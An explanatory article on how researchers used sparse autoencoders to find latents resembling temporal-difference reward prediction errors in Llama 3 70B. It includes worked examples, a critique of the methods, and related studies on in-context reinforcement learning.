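# Using sparse autoencoders to find features that resemble reward prediction errors in language models

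## What are reward prediction errors and sparse autoencoders?

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward it expected. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, programs improve by trial and error and use reward prediction errors to correct their expectations. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network used to study what happens inside a larger one. It rewrites the larger network's internal activity as a short list of active features, in the hope that people can interpret each feature separately.

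Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find signals that resemble reward prediction errors in large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one piece at a time. A language model can get better at a simple game when its prompt contains a record of earlier rounds and the points they earned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked inside Llama 3 70B during such games and found features that rise and fall much as a prediction error would. How much this finding means depends on the details of both reward prediction errors and sparse autoencoders.

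### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps taken by a learner, called an agent. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position on a board, and picks an action. The task then returns a reward, which is a number, and puts the agent in a new state. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole series, so a good action may give no immediate reward but lead to larger rewards later.

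The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total future reward that an agent can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so a reward two steps later counts γ² times as much. With γ = 0.99, rewards in the next few steps count almost as much as an immediate reward, while with γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

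An agent new to a task does not know the true Q-values and has to estimate them. Temporal difference (TD) learning improves each estimate with the help of the one that follows it. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The TD error, written δ, is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where "max" picks out the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in the new state. The first two terms together are a revised estimate of what the action was worth, now that the agent has seen the reward and knows where it has landed. The last term is the old estimate. A positive δ means that things went better than expected, a negative δ that they went worse. The agent then moves the old estimate a small part of the way towards the revised one:

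Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

The learning rate α sets the size of the move. This version of TD learning is called Q-learning, and it assumes that the agent will take the best available action from the next state onwards.

A reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. The TD error is a form of it that also counts future reward. Setting γ to 0 removes the future-reward term and leaves δ = r − Q(s, a). Demircan and colleagues call a Q-learning model with this setting myopic because it learns only about immediate rewards. Psychologists who study animal learning call it the Rescorla-Wagner model.

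### A worked example

One game that Llama 3 70B played has two steps. The player first picks Left or Right. Left leads to an apple and Right to an orange, and neither gives any points. The player then picks Left or Right again and receives some points, and the episode ends. In one episode in the prompt, the player picks Right, reaches the orange, picks Left and receives 6 points. Let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the settings that Demircan and colleagues used for this game, and let every Q-value start at 0.

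The player picks Right and sees the orange. There is no reward, and both actions at the orange have a Q-value of 0, so δ = 0 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 0. The player then picks Left and gets 6 points. The episode is over, so there is no next state to value, and δ = 6 − 0 = 6. The Q-value of Left at the orange rises from 0 to 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

Now let the player make the same choices again. On seeing the orange there is still no reward, but the orange has become a state worth something: δ = 0 + 0.99 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.594. The Q-value of the opening choice, Right, rises to 0.0594. When the 6 points arrive, the agent already expects 0.6 of them, so δ = 6 − 0.6 = 5.4. Further repeats give these errors:

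| Episode | δ on seeing the orange | δ on receiving 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 1.069 | 4.86 |
| 11 | 2.301 | 2.092 |
| 30 | 0.902 | 0.283 |

At first, the whole error occurs when the points arrive. From the eleventh episode, the larger error occurs earlier, at the orange, which gives no points but signals that they are near. Eventually both errors shrink toward zero, as the Q-value of Left at the orange approaches 6 and the Q-value of Right at the start approaches 5.94, which is 0.99 × 6.

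Suppose the player then makes the usual choices and gets 0 points. The error is δ = 0 − 6 = −6, and the Q-value falls from 6 to 5.4. A player who had never seen the 6 points would have an error of 0 for the same outcome. The error therefore depends on the history as well as the points just received, which helps distinguish a prediction error from a plain record of reward.

A myopic model with the same learning rate would have the same errors in the right-hand column, but its errors in the middle column would all be 0, because seeing the orange brings no immediate reward. In this game, the two models' errors therefore differ only on arrival at the fruit.

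### Why the signal is famous

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal results on temporal-difference (TD) methods, though Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used one in 1959. Sutton gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Conventional learning methods wait until Saturday and compare each forecast with the weather, while a TD method compares each forecast with the next day's forecast. If the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Monday and a 75% chance on Tuesday, the TD method immediately raises its forecasts for days like Monday.

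Learning from a later guess can work better than learning from the actual outcome, because the guess can draw on many past outcomes instead of one. Sutton illustrates this with a board game. A player reaches a position never seen before, which leads to a position that long experience has shown to lose 90% of the time, but the player happens to win. A learner that uses only the outcome rates the new position as good, while a TD learner rates it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses.

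The signal became even better known through neuroscience. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, interpreted recordings from individual monkey neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. In one task, a monkey received a reward for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of these neurons fired a short burst just after the reward. After several days of training, they fired the burst when the light came on instead, and did not respond to the reward. If an expected reward did not arrive, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the time the reward was due.

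The worked example shows the same shifts. A positive error moves to the earliest reliable sign of reward, and a negative error occurs when the reward is missing. But the error at the orange eventually fades because the player's own choice predicts the orange, whereas nothing predicted the light, so the burst at the light could persist. Schultz and colleagues note that novel stimuli also activated the neurons, though for most stimuli this lasted only a few presentations.

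David Badre, a neuroscientist at Brown University, told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the 1997 paper and a 1996 forerunner had revealed a "striking correspondence" between biological learning and the error signals of artificial systems. That history is part of why researchers looked for a TD error in a language model.

### What there is to look at inside a language model

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which has 8,192 entries in Llama 3 70B. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 80 in this model, each with two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

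Each part adds its output to the vector it reads, so at any depth, the vector at a given token is the sum of the original token vector and everything the blocks so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later blocks read what earlier blocks added. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

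In the two-step game, the model's choice comes right after the word "pick". Any information from earlier episodes that the model uses to make that choice must have reached the residual stream at "pick" by the last block. The residual stream there is therefore a sensible place to search for anything like a Q-value or a TD error.

Checking each of the 8,192 numbers separately to see whether it follows δ is unlikely to reveal much. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the model's weights to match would change every coordinate but leave the model's behavior the same. A quantity that the model uses is more likely to lie along some direction, which is a fixed weighted mixture of many coordinates, than along one axis.

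Even in the feed-forward networks, where the neurons provide natural axes, individual neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things, in a small language model. It responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One hypothesised cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). There are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so they overlap. This works as long as only a few features are active at once.

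### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It takes in a vector h from the model, describes it by the activities of a few features, and rebuilds the vector from that description. The first half, the encoder, computes

f = ReLU(E·h + b)

where E is a table of weights and b a list of constants, both of which the SAE learns. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. The result, f, is a list with one activity for each feature. The second half, the decoder, computes

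ĥ = D·f + c

with another table D and another list of constants c. Each column of D is a direction in the space of h, so the decoder adds up a handful of directions, each in proportion to the activity of its feature. The features of an SAE are also known as latents. A latent thus has an activity that changes from token to token and a direction that stays the same.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

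loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β × (sum of the activities in f)

The first part, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second part is the sparsity penalty, weighted by β.

To see what the penalty does, suppose h has only two coordinates and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The SAE can reconstruct h = (3, 4) perfectly in two ways. It can activate the first latent at 3 and the second at 4, or it can activate only the third at 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The reconstruction loss is zero either way, but the activities sum to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the single latent.

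The penalty makes the reconstruction less accurate. With β = 0.2, the lowest loss in this example comes at an activity of 4.9 instead of 5, because the lower activity reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Shu and colleagues describe this shrinkage as a known bias of the design, and some newer SAEs avoid it by keeping a fixed number of the largest activities and setting the rest to zero. A larger β gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction, so whoever trains the SAE has to balance the two.

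SAEs usually have many more latents than the vector has coordinates. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) applies a separate SAE after every block of GPT-2, an early language model. Each SAE has about 32,000 latents, while GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions.

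An SAE learns to compress and rebuild vectors, and its loss has no term for rewards, values or errors. People work out what each latent responds to after training. A latent that follows δ is more interesting because nobody trained it to, but it may still not be a real part of the model's workings. Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, and remained agnostic. Later work has raised more specific doubts about SAEs.

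### Learning from rewards in the prompt

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the correction αδ changes something the agent stores, either a table of Q-values or the weights of a network. A language model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so if it improves at a game during the prompt, the improvement has to come from the growing text of the prompt. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in-context reinforcement learning for cases in which a network with fixed weights gets better at a new task as its record of the task grows. According to the survey, the usual hypothesis is that the network runs some reinforcement learning algorithm in its forward pass, the computation from input to output.

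A transformer can implement TD learning. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved that, with suitable weights, each layer of a simplified transformer carries out exactly one round of TD updates on the data in its prompt. When they trained such transformers to estimate values in many randomly generated tasks, training produced the weights for TD learning. But the training method was itself TD learning, and the tasks required good value estimates. A language model is trained to predict the next token in ordinary text, and it is much less clear why that should produce a TD error.

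It is not settled whether language models learn from the rewards they are shown. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, put a model's earlier answers back into the prompt, each with a numerical score, and asked it to try again. Answers improved over the rounds on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and other tasks, and performance dropped without the scores. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested six models on four benchmarks and found that flipping, randomising or removing the rewards left the improvement almost unchanged. Shuffled or corrupted records of past attempts helped as much as real ones. The wording of a task also matters. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models learn more slowly from rewards when the options lose their meaningful labels.

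The studies used different tasks and prompts, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, Kwon and colleagues' result means a rising score is poor evidence of reinforcement learning unless the experimenters also alter the rewards and find that the score improves less.

Even a model that uses the rewards may not need to compute a TD error. Q-learning keeps a running estimate and corrects it because it does not go back over everything that has happened. A transformer has the whole record in its prompt and can attend to any part of it at every step, so it could find the episode with the most points and copy the choices made there. Demircan and colleagues hypothesise that text prediction might still favour TD learning because it could help a model build a more general picture of the task it is reading about. In the worked example, the choices alone would not show which method a model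 had used. After a few repeats of the 6-point episode, a program that copies the best episode and a program that runs Q-learning would both favour Right and then Left, but only the second would have computed δ.

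## How is a latent that tracks TD errors found?

A model's choices can look the same whether or not it computes δ, so Demircan and colleagues searched for δ in its internal activity. They wrote a task as text and saved Llama's residual stream at one kind of word. They then calculated a TD error for every step, trained SAEs on the saved vectors, and looked for the latent whose activity followed the errors most closely. Anyone with access to a model's internal activity can repeat this, but several settings affect what the search can find.

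### Turning a task into vectors

In the prompt for the two-step game, the researchers tell Llama that it is an "optimal reinforcement learning agent" with two actions and that it should get as many points as possible within an episode. A record of the game follows. Whenever the record reaches the words "You pick", a program samples Left or Right using the probabilities Llama gives them, then adds the choice and its result to the record. The researchers do 100 runs of 30 episodes each. In the first 7 episodes of each run, the program picks at random so that Llama does not have to do all the exploring.

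They also collected vectors from two versions of the game in which the rules change halfway through. In one, the rewards change, and in the other, the choices start to lead to different places. Both changes cause large positive or negative TD errors. In a stable game, the errors shrink as the Q-values become accurate, which would give an SAE less to learn from.

In the other two tasks, Llama only reads a sequence and predicts what comes next. The grid task uses records of 50 Q-learning agents, each moving from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a 5 × 5 grid. An agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for any other step. Llama reads the agent's position and rewards, and predicts the agent's next move. In the graph task, the prompt is a list of words such as "cake , horse , gift", generated by a random walk through a network of 15 words. There are no rewards, and Llama predicts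 the next word.

The researchers saved the residual stream after each of the 80 blocks, always at the token just before the one Llama has to predict. The saved token is "pick" in the two-step game, "go" on the grid and the comma in the graph task. Keeping to one token matters, since the vectors at "orange" and "points" would differ simply because the words differ.

The choice of token also determines which error a latent can track. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activity at "pick" can depend only on what has already happened. In the worked example, the latest event at the first "pick" of the second episode is the 6 points that ended the first episode, with an error of 6. At the next "pick", it is the arrival at the orange, with an error of 0.594. A replication must therefore pair each vector with the error from the step that has just ended. The next step's error does not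 exist yet, although it could still correlate with the activity because the game is so repetitive.

The tokens "pick" and "go" come just before a choice, so they are better places to look for Q-values than for a TD error. In Q-learning, the agent no longer needs the error once it has used it to correct its estimate. Llama could make an equivalent correction several tokens earlier, while processing the number of points. If it then passed on only the corrected value, a search at "pick" would miss the error.

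### Calculating the errors

The TD errors come from a separate Q-learning model that goes through the same episodes as Llama. For the two-step game, the researchers fitted this model to Llama's choices. The model turns its Q-values into choice probabilities with a softmax, which gives more probability to actions with higher values, and it fits well if it gives high probability to the choices Llama made. The grid task needs no fitting, since Q-learning agents produced the record and their errors are known. In the graph task, the quantity to learn is how often each word will soon appear, so the error at each step is a list of 15 numbers, one for each word.

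The model differs from textbook Q-learning only in that it averages the TD error over the last k transitions (moves from one state to the next). Demircan and colleagues chose this because a transformer can easily draw on several past episodes at once. They used k = 4 in the two-step game and the whole history in the other tasks.

The size of k matters a lot in a game with two transitions per episode. In the worked example, which used k = 1, the errors from the second payment of 6 points to the fourth are 5.4, 1.07, 4.86, 1.44 and 4.37. Averaging each with the three errors before it gives 3.00, 3.27, 2.98, 3.19 and 2.94. (This ignores the effect averaging would have on the Q-values.) Every set of four contains two arrivals at the orange and two payments, so the difference between them almost disappears, leaving slower changes and the sudden jumps that follow a change of rules. A latent can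 therefore match the averaged series without responding differently to fruit and points, even though that difference in response was the clearest sign of TD learning in the worked example.

The researchers chose k = 4 because it fit both Llama's behavior and its internal activity well. This is reasonable, but it means the TD errors were partly selected to resemble the activity they were then compared with.

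These are the main settings for each task. The discount factor γ was 0.99 throughout.

| | Two-step game | Grid | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's part | chooses actions | predicts an agent's moves | predicts the next word |
| Token | "pick" | "go" | comma |
| Runs | 100 per version | 50 | 20 |
| Steps per run | 60 | 320 | 401 |
| Learning rate α | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Transitions averaged, k | 4 | all so far | all so far |
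| Latents per SAE | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Passes through the data | 30 | 15 | 20 |

### Training the sparse autoencoders

Each of the three tasks has its own 80 SAEs, one per block, for a total of 240. The SAEs for the two-step game and the grid have 16,384 latents, twice the 8,192 entries in Llama's vectors, and those for the graph task have 8,192. Each SAE for the two-step game was trained on 18,000 vectors, the number that 100 runs of 60 choices in each of three versions would give.

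The loss, as Demircan and colleagues print it, is

L = ‖h − h̃‖₂² + β‖σ(f(h))‖₁²

Here h is the original vector, h̃ is the rebuilt one, f is the encoder before the ReLU, and σ is the ReLU. The first term is the usual squared distance. In the second, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the activities. The printed formula squares this sum, but the standard loss that Shu and colleagues give does not. Squaring puts more of the penalty on tokens with high total activity. In the earlier example with h = (3, 4), the penalties for the two ways of rebuilding the vector would be 49β and 25β instead of 7β and 5β, so the single latent still has the lower penalty. The accompanying text mentions only minimising the sum, so the square may be a slip, and a careful replication would try both versions.

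All the SAEs used a penalty weight β of 1e-05. They were trained with Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights in small steps, with a learning rate of 1e-04 and batches of 256 vectors. The effect of β depends on how the software computes the formula's first term. The formula adds up the squared errors of all 8,192 coordinates, but many programs average them by default, which would make the penalty 8,192 times stronger relative to that term.

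The effect of β also depends on the scale of the vectors. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2* that the lengths of raw vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between parts of a model, so the same β could be a heavy penalty in one block and a negligible one in another. Before training, Demircan and colleagues divided all the vectors from a block by their average length and multiplied them by √8192, which made the average length about 90.5 in every block. They reversed the scaling when they put a rebuilt vector back into Llama.

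After training, Demircan and colleagues found at most a few dozen latents in any block with non-zero variance, meaning that their activity changed at all over the data. More than 16,000 of the 16,384 latents in a two-step SAE therefore played no part in the search. Counting latents with non-zero variance differs from the more common practice of counting those active at a typical token.

### Matching latents to errors

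The search computes the correlation coefficient r between the activity of each remaining latent and each candidate quantity. The coefficient is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in proportion as the other rises.

Suppose that a latent has activities of 0, 5, 1 and 4 at four successive steps, and that the TD errors there are 0, 6, 0.594 and 5.4, as in the first two episodes of the worked example. The average activity is 2.5 and the average error is about 3. The differences from the average are −2.5, 2.5, −1.5 and 1.5 for the activity, and about −3, 3, −2.4 and 2.4 for the error. Multiplying these in pairs and adding up gives 22.21. The squared differences add up to 17 for the activity and 29.55 for the error, so

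r = 22.21 / √(17 × 29.55) ≈ 0.99

This would be an excellent match, although a latent that tracked only reward could score nearly as well. The points received at the four steps were 0, 6, 0 and 6, and their correlation with the activity is 0.97.

For this reason, the researchers repeated the search with rival quantities. They compared the errors of the full Q-learning model with those of the myopic model, which ignores future reward. For the grid, they added an agent trained on random rewards. For the graph task, they used a learner that counts how often one word follows another. In each block, they kept the highest correlation for each quantity. The graph task has one error for every word, so they took the best latent for each word and averaged the results. In the two-step game, the latent that best matched the TD error was in block 34. This is the TD latent that they later switched off.

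Demircan and colleagues searched latents instead of raw coordinates partly because models spread concepts over many coordinates, and partly to limit the number of comparisons. The 80 blocks have 655,360 coordinates in total, and some will match any series by chance. To keep the risk of even one false match at 5%, the simplest statistical correction would require a p-value below about 0.00000008 for each coordinate. With 30 varying latents per block, there are only 2,400 comparisons, and the threshold rises to about 0.00002. Raw coordinates can still be searched with other tools. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) used trained probes to pick out individual neurons that appeared to carry values and prediction errors.

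The same method works for any quantity that a researcher can calculate at each step. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, applied it to Llama 3.1 70B playing *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. They trained an SAE for each layer on the model's vectors for the available elements, then looked for latents that correlated with uncertainty, which is high for elements the model has seldom used, and empowerment, which is high for elements that open up many new combinations. The best latent for uncertainty was in layer 2 (r = 0.73), and the best for empowerment was in layer 72 (r = 0.55). Uncertainty here is calculated from only two inputs, the number of trials so far and the number of times the model has chosen the element, so a high correlation with it need not mean that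 the model is running anything as complex as a learning algorithm.

### The problem of negative errors

A TD error can be negative, but because of the ReLU, the activity of a latent cannot. An SAE has two ways around this.

A single latent can have a raised baseline. For example, its activities could be 0, 6 and 12 when the errors are −6, 0 and 6. The correlation r is then 1, because adding a constant to a series does not change r. Dopamine neurons have a baseline of this kind, which is their resting rate.

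Alternatively, two latents can represent the error together, with one active at 0, 0 and 6 and the other at 6, 0 and 0. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the error exactly. But their individual correlations with the error are only 0.87 and −0.87, and a search that scores latents one at a time doesn't score the combination. If it also looks only for the highest positive correlation, it will miss the second latent.

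The sparsity penalty is lower for the pair, whose activities add up to 12 over the three steps, compared with 18 for the single latent. Squaring the activity at each step, as in the printed loss, widens the gap. The best correlation with any single latent may therefore understate how much information about the error an SAE has captured.

How much this matters depends on the task. In the stable version of the two-step game, rewards are fixed and never negative, so a basic Q-learning model that starts from zero approaches the true values from below and its errors are never negative. Negative errors appear only when the rules change for the worse. On the grid, nearly every step gives a reward of −1, so an agent that starts with Q-values of zero has an error of −1 on its first ordinary step. A latent that tracks the error there must either start high and fall with the error, or rise as the error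 falls.

Newer SAE designs also have the problem that activities cannot go below zero. McDougall and colleagues, for example, use a JumpReLU, which sets an activity to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for each latent. This avoids the shrinkage caused by the standard penalty, but does not allow negative activities.

### Task-specific and general-purpose autoencoders

Demircan and colleagues list the narrowness of their SAEs as a limitation. An SAE trained on 18,000 vectors from one game describes how Llama's activity varies in that game and is of no use for finding similar signals elsewhere. The tasks are also hard to compare, because the TD latents for the two-step game and the grid belong to different SAEs. Their correlations with TD errors alone cannot show whether Llama uses the same direction in both tasks.

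The alternative is a general-purpose SAE trained on ordinary text, which requires far more data. According to *ContextBench* (2025), one SAE from Google's first Gemma Scope release has 16,384 latents, the same number as the two-step SAEs, but was trained on more than 4 billion tokens. That is over 200,000 times as many vectors as the two-step SAEs were trained on.

Several research groups have released such SAEs for anyone to use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five collections, including its own:

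| Collection | Language models covered | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama, a public dataset |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 family | proprietary |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 family | proprietary |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families | proprietary |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | instruction-tuned Qwen3 models | FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset |

None of these SAE collections covers Llama 3 70B, so nobody can rerun the original search with ready-made latents. However, some cover other large models. Gemma Scope 2 covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes SAEs for all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model.

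There seems to be no published search for TD errors with any of these collections. In the closest study, *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B play three betting games and used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to read the models' activity at each bet. For each of three measures of risky betting, such as how much the model raised its stake after a loss, they selected the 200 most closely related latents and combined them to predict that measure in held-out games. The predictions explained at most 31% of the variation, and in most cases less than 15%. Pushing a model's activity along the direction used for these predictions did not change its bets. The study shows how to test latents on new games, and that general-purpose latents can carry a detectable but weak signal in a task with rewards, although risky betting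 is not itself a prediction error.

A weak signal might be due to the SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that six SAEs from Llama Scope each failed to reconstruct between 32% and 42% of the variation in the model's activations. A quantity that matters in a reward game but rarely in ordinary text could easily be in the missing part, or spread thinly over many latents. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes a case of such spreading in Gemma 2 2B. A probe that used the whole activation vector distinguished two situations facing an AI agent with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, while fifty latents from a Gemma Scope SAE reached only 0.80. Failing to find a TD latent in a general-purpose SAE would therefore be weak evidence that the model has no such signal.

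Finding such a latent in a general-purpose SAE would be more informative than finding one in a task-specific SAE. The latent would have emerged without any training on the game, and researchers could look up what else activates it, for instance whether it responds to stories in which things turn out better than expected. Demircan and colleagues suggest two compromises: training SAEs on a large and varied set of reinforcement learning tasks, or training a general-purpose SAE further on such tasks. McDougall and colleagues have used the second approach for a different purpose. They took SAEs trained on ordinary text and trained them further on chat conversations, which was faster than training new ones from scratch and let them compare the latents directly before and after the extra training.

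## What did language models show in tasks with rewards?

Llama 3 70B learned the two-step game from the record in its prompt, and the search found latents whose activations track TD errors both in that game and on the grid. The model's behavior matters as much as the latents, because there would be little reason to expect a learning signal inside Llama if it had not improved, or had improved without using the rewards.

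### Playing the two-step game

Over 100 runs of 30 episodes, Llama 3 70B earned significantly more points than random play, and it often settled on the best path through the game. The smaller Llama 3 8B stayed roughly at chance. Demircan and colleagues took this as a sign that the ability emerges with scale, though two models are limited evidence for that. They did not search the 8B model for latents, so we don't know whether a model that fails to learn has them too.

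The game has only four paths, and in the standard version their rewards never change, so a player who has seen the best path once can play perfectly from then on. Each run starts with seven random episodes. If there is a single best path, each random episode has a one in four chance of taking it, and the chance that all seven miss it is 0.75⁷, or about 13%. The best path would therefore already be in the prompt in about 87% of runs when Llama began to choose for itself. This makes the game a reasonable test of whether Llama can use rewards, but a poor test of exploration.

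### Which learning rule predicts the choices?

The researchers fitted Q-learning, its myopic version, and a repetition model to Llama's choices. The repetition model ignores rewards and predicts each choice from how often the player has made it in the same state before.

The researchers scored each model by its negative log-likelihood. Each choice adds −ln p to the score, where p is the probability the model gave to the action Llama took. A choice predicted with probability 0.9 adds 0.11, one predicted with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one predicted with 0.1 adds 2.30, so a lower score is better.

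| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Average probability, 4,600 choices | Average probability, 6,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2729 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Myopic | 2864 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Repetition | 5745 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Coin flip | 3188 or 4159 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Demircan and colleagues give only the scores of the three fitted models. The other numbers come from dividing each score by the number of choices, which gives the average of −ln p, and converting that average into a probability, the geometric mean of p. Llama made 4,600 free choices, two in each of 23 episodes in each of 100 runs. The total to divide by is 6,000 if the researchers also scored the random choices in the first seven episodes.

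On either count, Q-learning predicts a typical choice only somewhat better than a coin flip. Some of this error is unavoidable because the program sampled each choice from Llama's own probabilities. If Llama gave Left a 70% chance, no model could have predicted the choice reliably. Scoring Llama's probabilities the same way would show how close Q-learning comes to the best possible score.

The comparison with the myopic model is meant to show whether Llama takes future rewards into account. The two models differ only in how they value the opening choice. A plain myopic model always values both openings at 0 and gives each a probability of 0.5, so Q-learning's advantage of 135 should come almost entirely from the opening choices. Spread over 2,300 opening choices, that advantage raises the average probability from 0.50 to about 0.53.

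This gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. A paired t-test, which compares the two models run by run, gave t(99) = −3.40 and p = 0.001. This t value implies that the average advantage was only about a third of its standard deviation across runs. If the differences were roughly normally distributed, the myopic model would have predicted better in more than a third of the runs.

The repetition model did far worse than a coin flip. It could have matched the coin flip by giving every action a probability of 0.5 if it had been free to weaken its preference for repeated actions. The model was therefore probably too confident, and its score does not show that Llama has no tendency to repeat actions. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model.

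Small models can have a very strong tendency to choose whichever option appears most often in the prompt. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. When the prompt repeated one option many times, the 2-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent option 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time.

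### Q-learning or planning?

Q-learning was the best of the models tested, but none of them was a planner. Psychologists designed the human version of the two-step task to distinguish planning from model-free methods like Q-learning, which store values but not where each action leads.

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes a version in which each opening choice leads to its usual second state 70% of the time and to the other state 30% of the time. Suppose Left usually leads to the apple, but this time it leads to the orange, where the player wins a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick Left again because a reward followed it, while a planner becomes more likely to pick Right because Right usually leads to the orange. People's choices show a mixture of the two.

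The version of the task given to Llama has no such rare transitions. Choosing right always leads to the same fruit, so a planner and a Q-learning agent come to prefer the same opening choice. Both take future rewards into account, so the comparison with the myopic model does not favor either.

The difference matters for the search for δ because the planner in Kool and colleagues' model still uses a reward prediction error to learn what each second-stage choice is worth, but does not need one on reaching the second stage. It works out the value of an opening choice when it has to make one. In the worked example, the planner would have the errors on receiving 6 points but would not need the errors on seeing the orange.

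The runs in which the transitions change halfway could help distinguish planning from Q-learning. A planner would change its first choice as soon as it had seen where the actions now led, while a Q-learning agent would change more slowly as it updated its old values. However, the reported comparison of models covers only the 100 runs of the standard game.

### The latents in the two-step game

Latents that track values emerge gradually across Llama's blocks. Some track the expected immediate reward, and others track Q-values. For example, one latent resembles the Q-value of the action Left. Both dip late in some runs, when the player reaches a state where Left is a bad choice.

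The latent in block 34 correlates best with the TD error, at r = 0.58. A linear relationship with the TD error therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in the latent's activity (r² = 0.34). A latent that tracks a simpler quantity, one that rises and falls with the TD error, might show a correlation of this size too.

The runs with a change halfway are a harder test for simpler explanations. When the rewards change, a latent that tracked only points would change too, so a change in the transitions is more revealing. Suppose that Right has a Q-value of 5.94 because it leads to the orange, and that it now leads to the apple, where the best choice is worth 2 points. On arrival, the error is

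δ = 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 5.94 = −3.96

although the player has received 0 points for the opening choice, just as in every earlier episode.

Demircan and colleagues plotted the block 34 latent against the TD error for six runs of each version of the game. The two curves make similar jumps when the rewards or transitions change. This is encouraging, but it is a visual comparison of 18 runs. The plots also rescale both curves to run from 0 to 1, so the timing of the jumps is easier to compare than their size. The researchers did not report a separate correlation for the steps just after a change, which would have been the most informative ones.

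### Predicting moves on a grid

Llama predicted the moves of 50 Q-learning agents on the 5 × 5 grid. At first, the agents mixed random moves with the moves they estimated to be best. They gradually made fewer random moves and made none after the fifteenth episode, so the later parts of each record are very repetitive.

Llama's predictions improved as it read more of a record. It could have managed this by learning the pattern of moves and ignoring the rewards, so the researchers kept the moves the same and altered the rewards in three ways:

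| Change to the rewards | Effect on Llama's predictions |
|---|---|
| Each reward set to +1 or −1 at random | worse than with the true rewards |
| Rewards removed from the text | no different while the agents explored, worse later |
| Plus and minus signs swapped | similar to removing the rewards, but a smaller effect |

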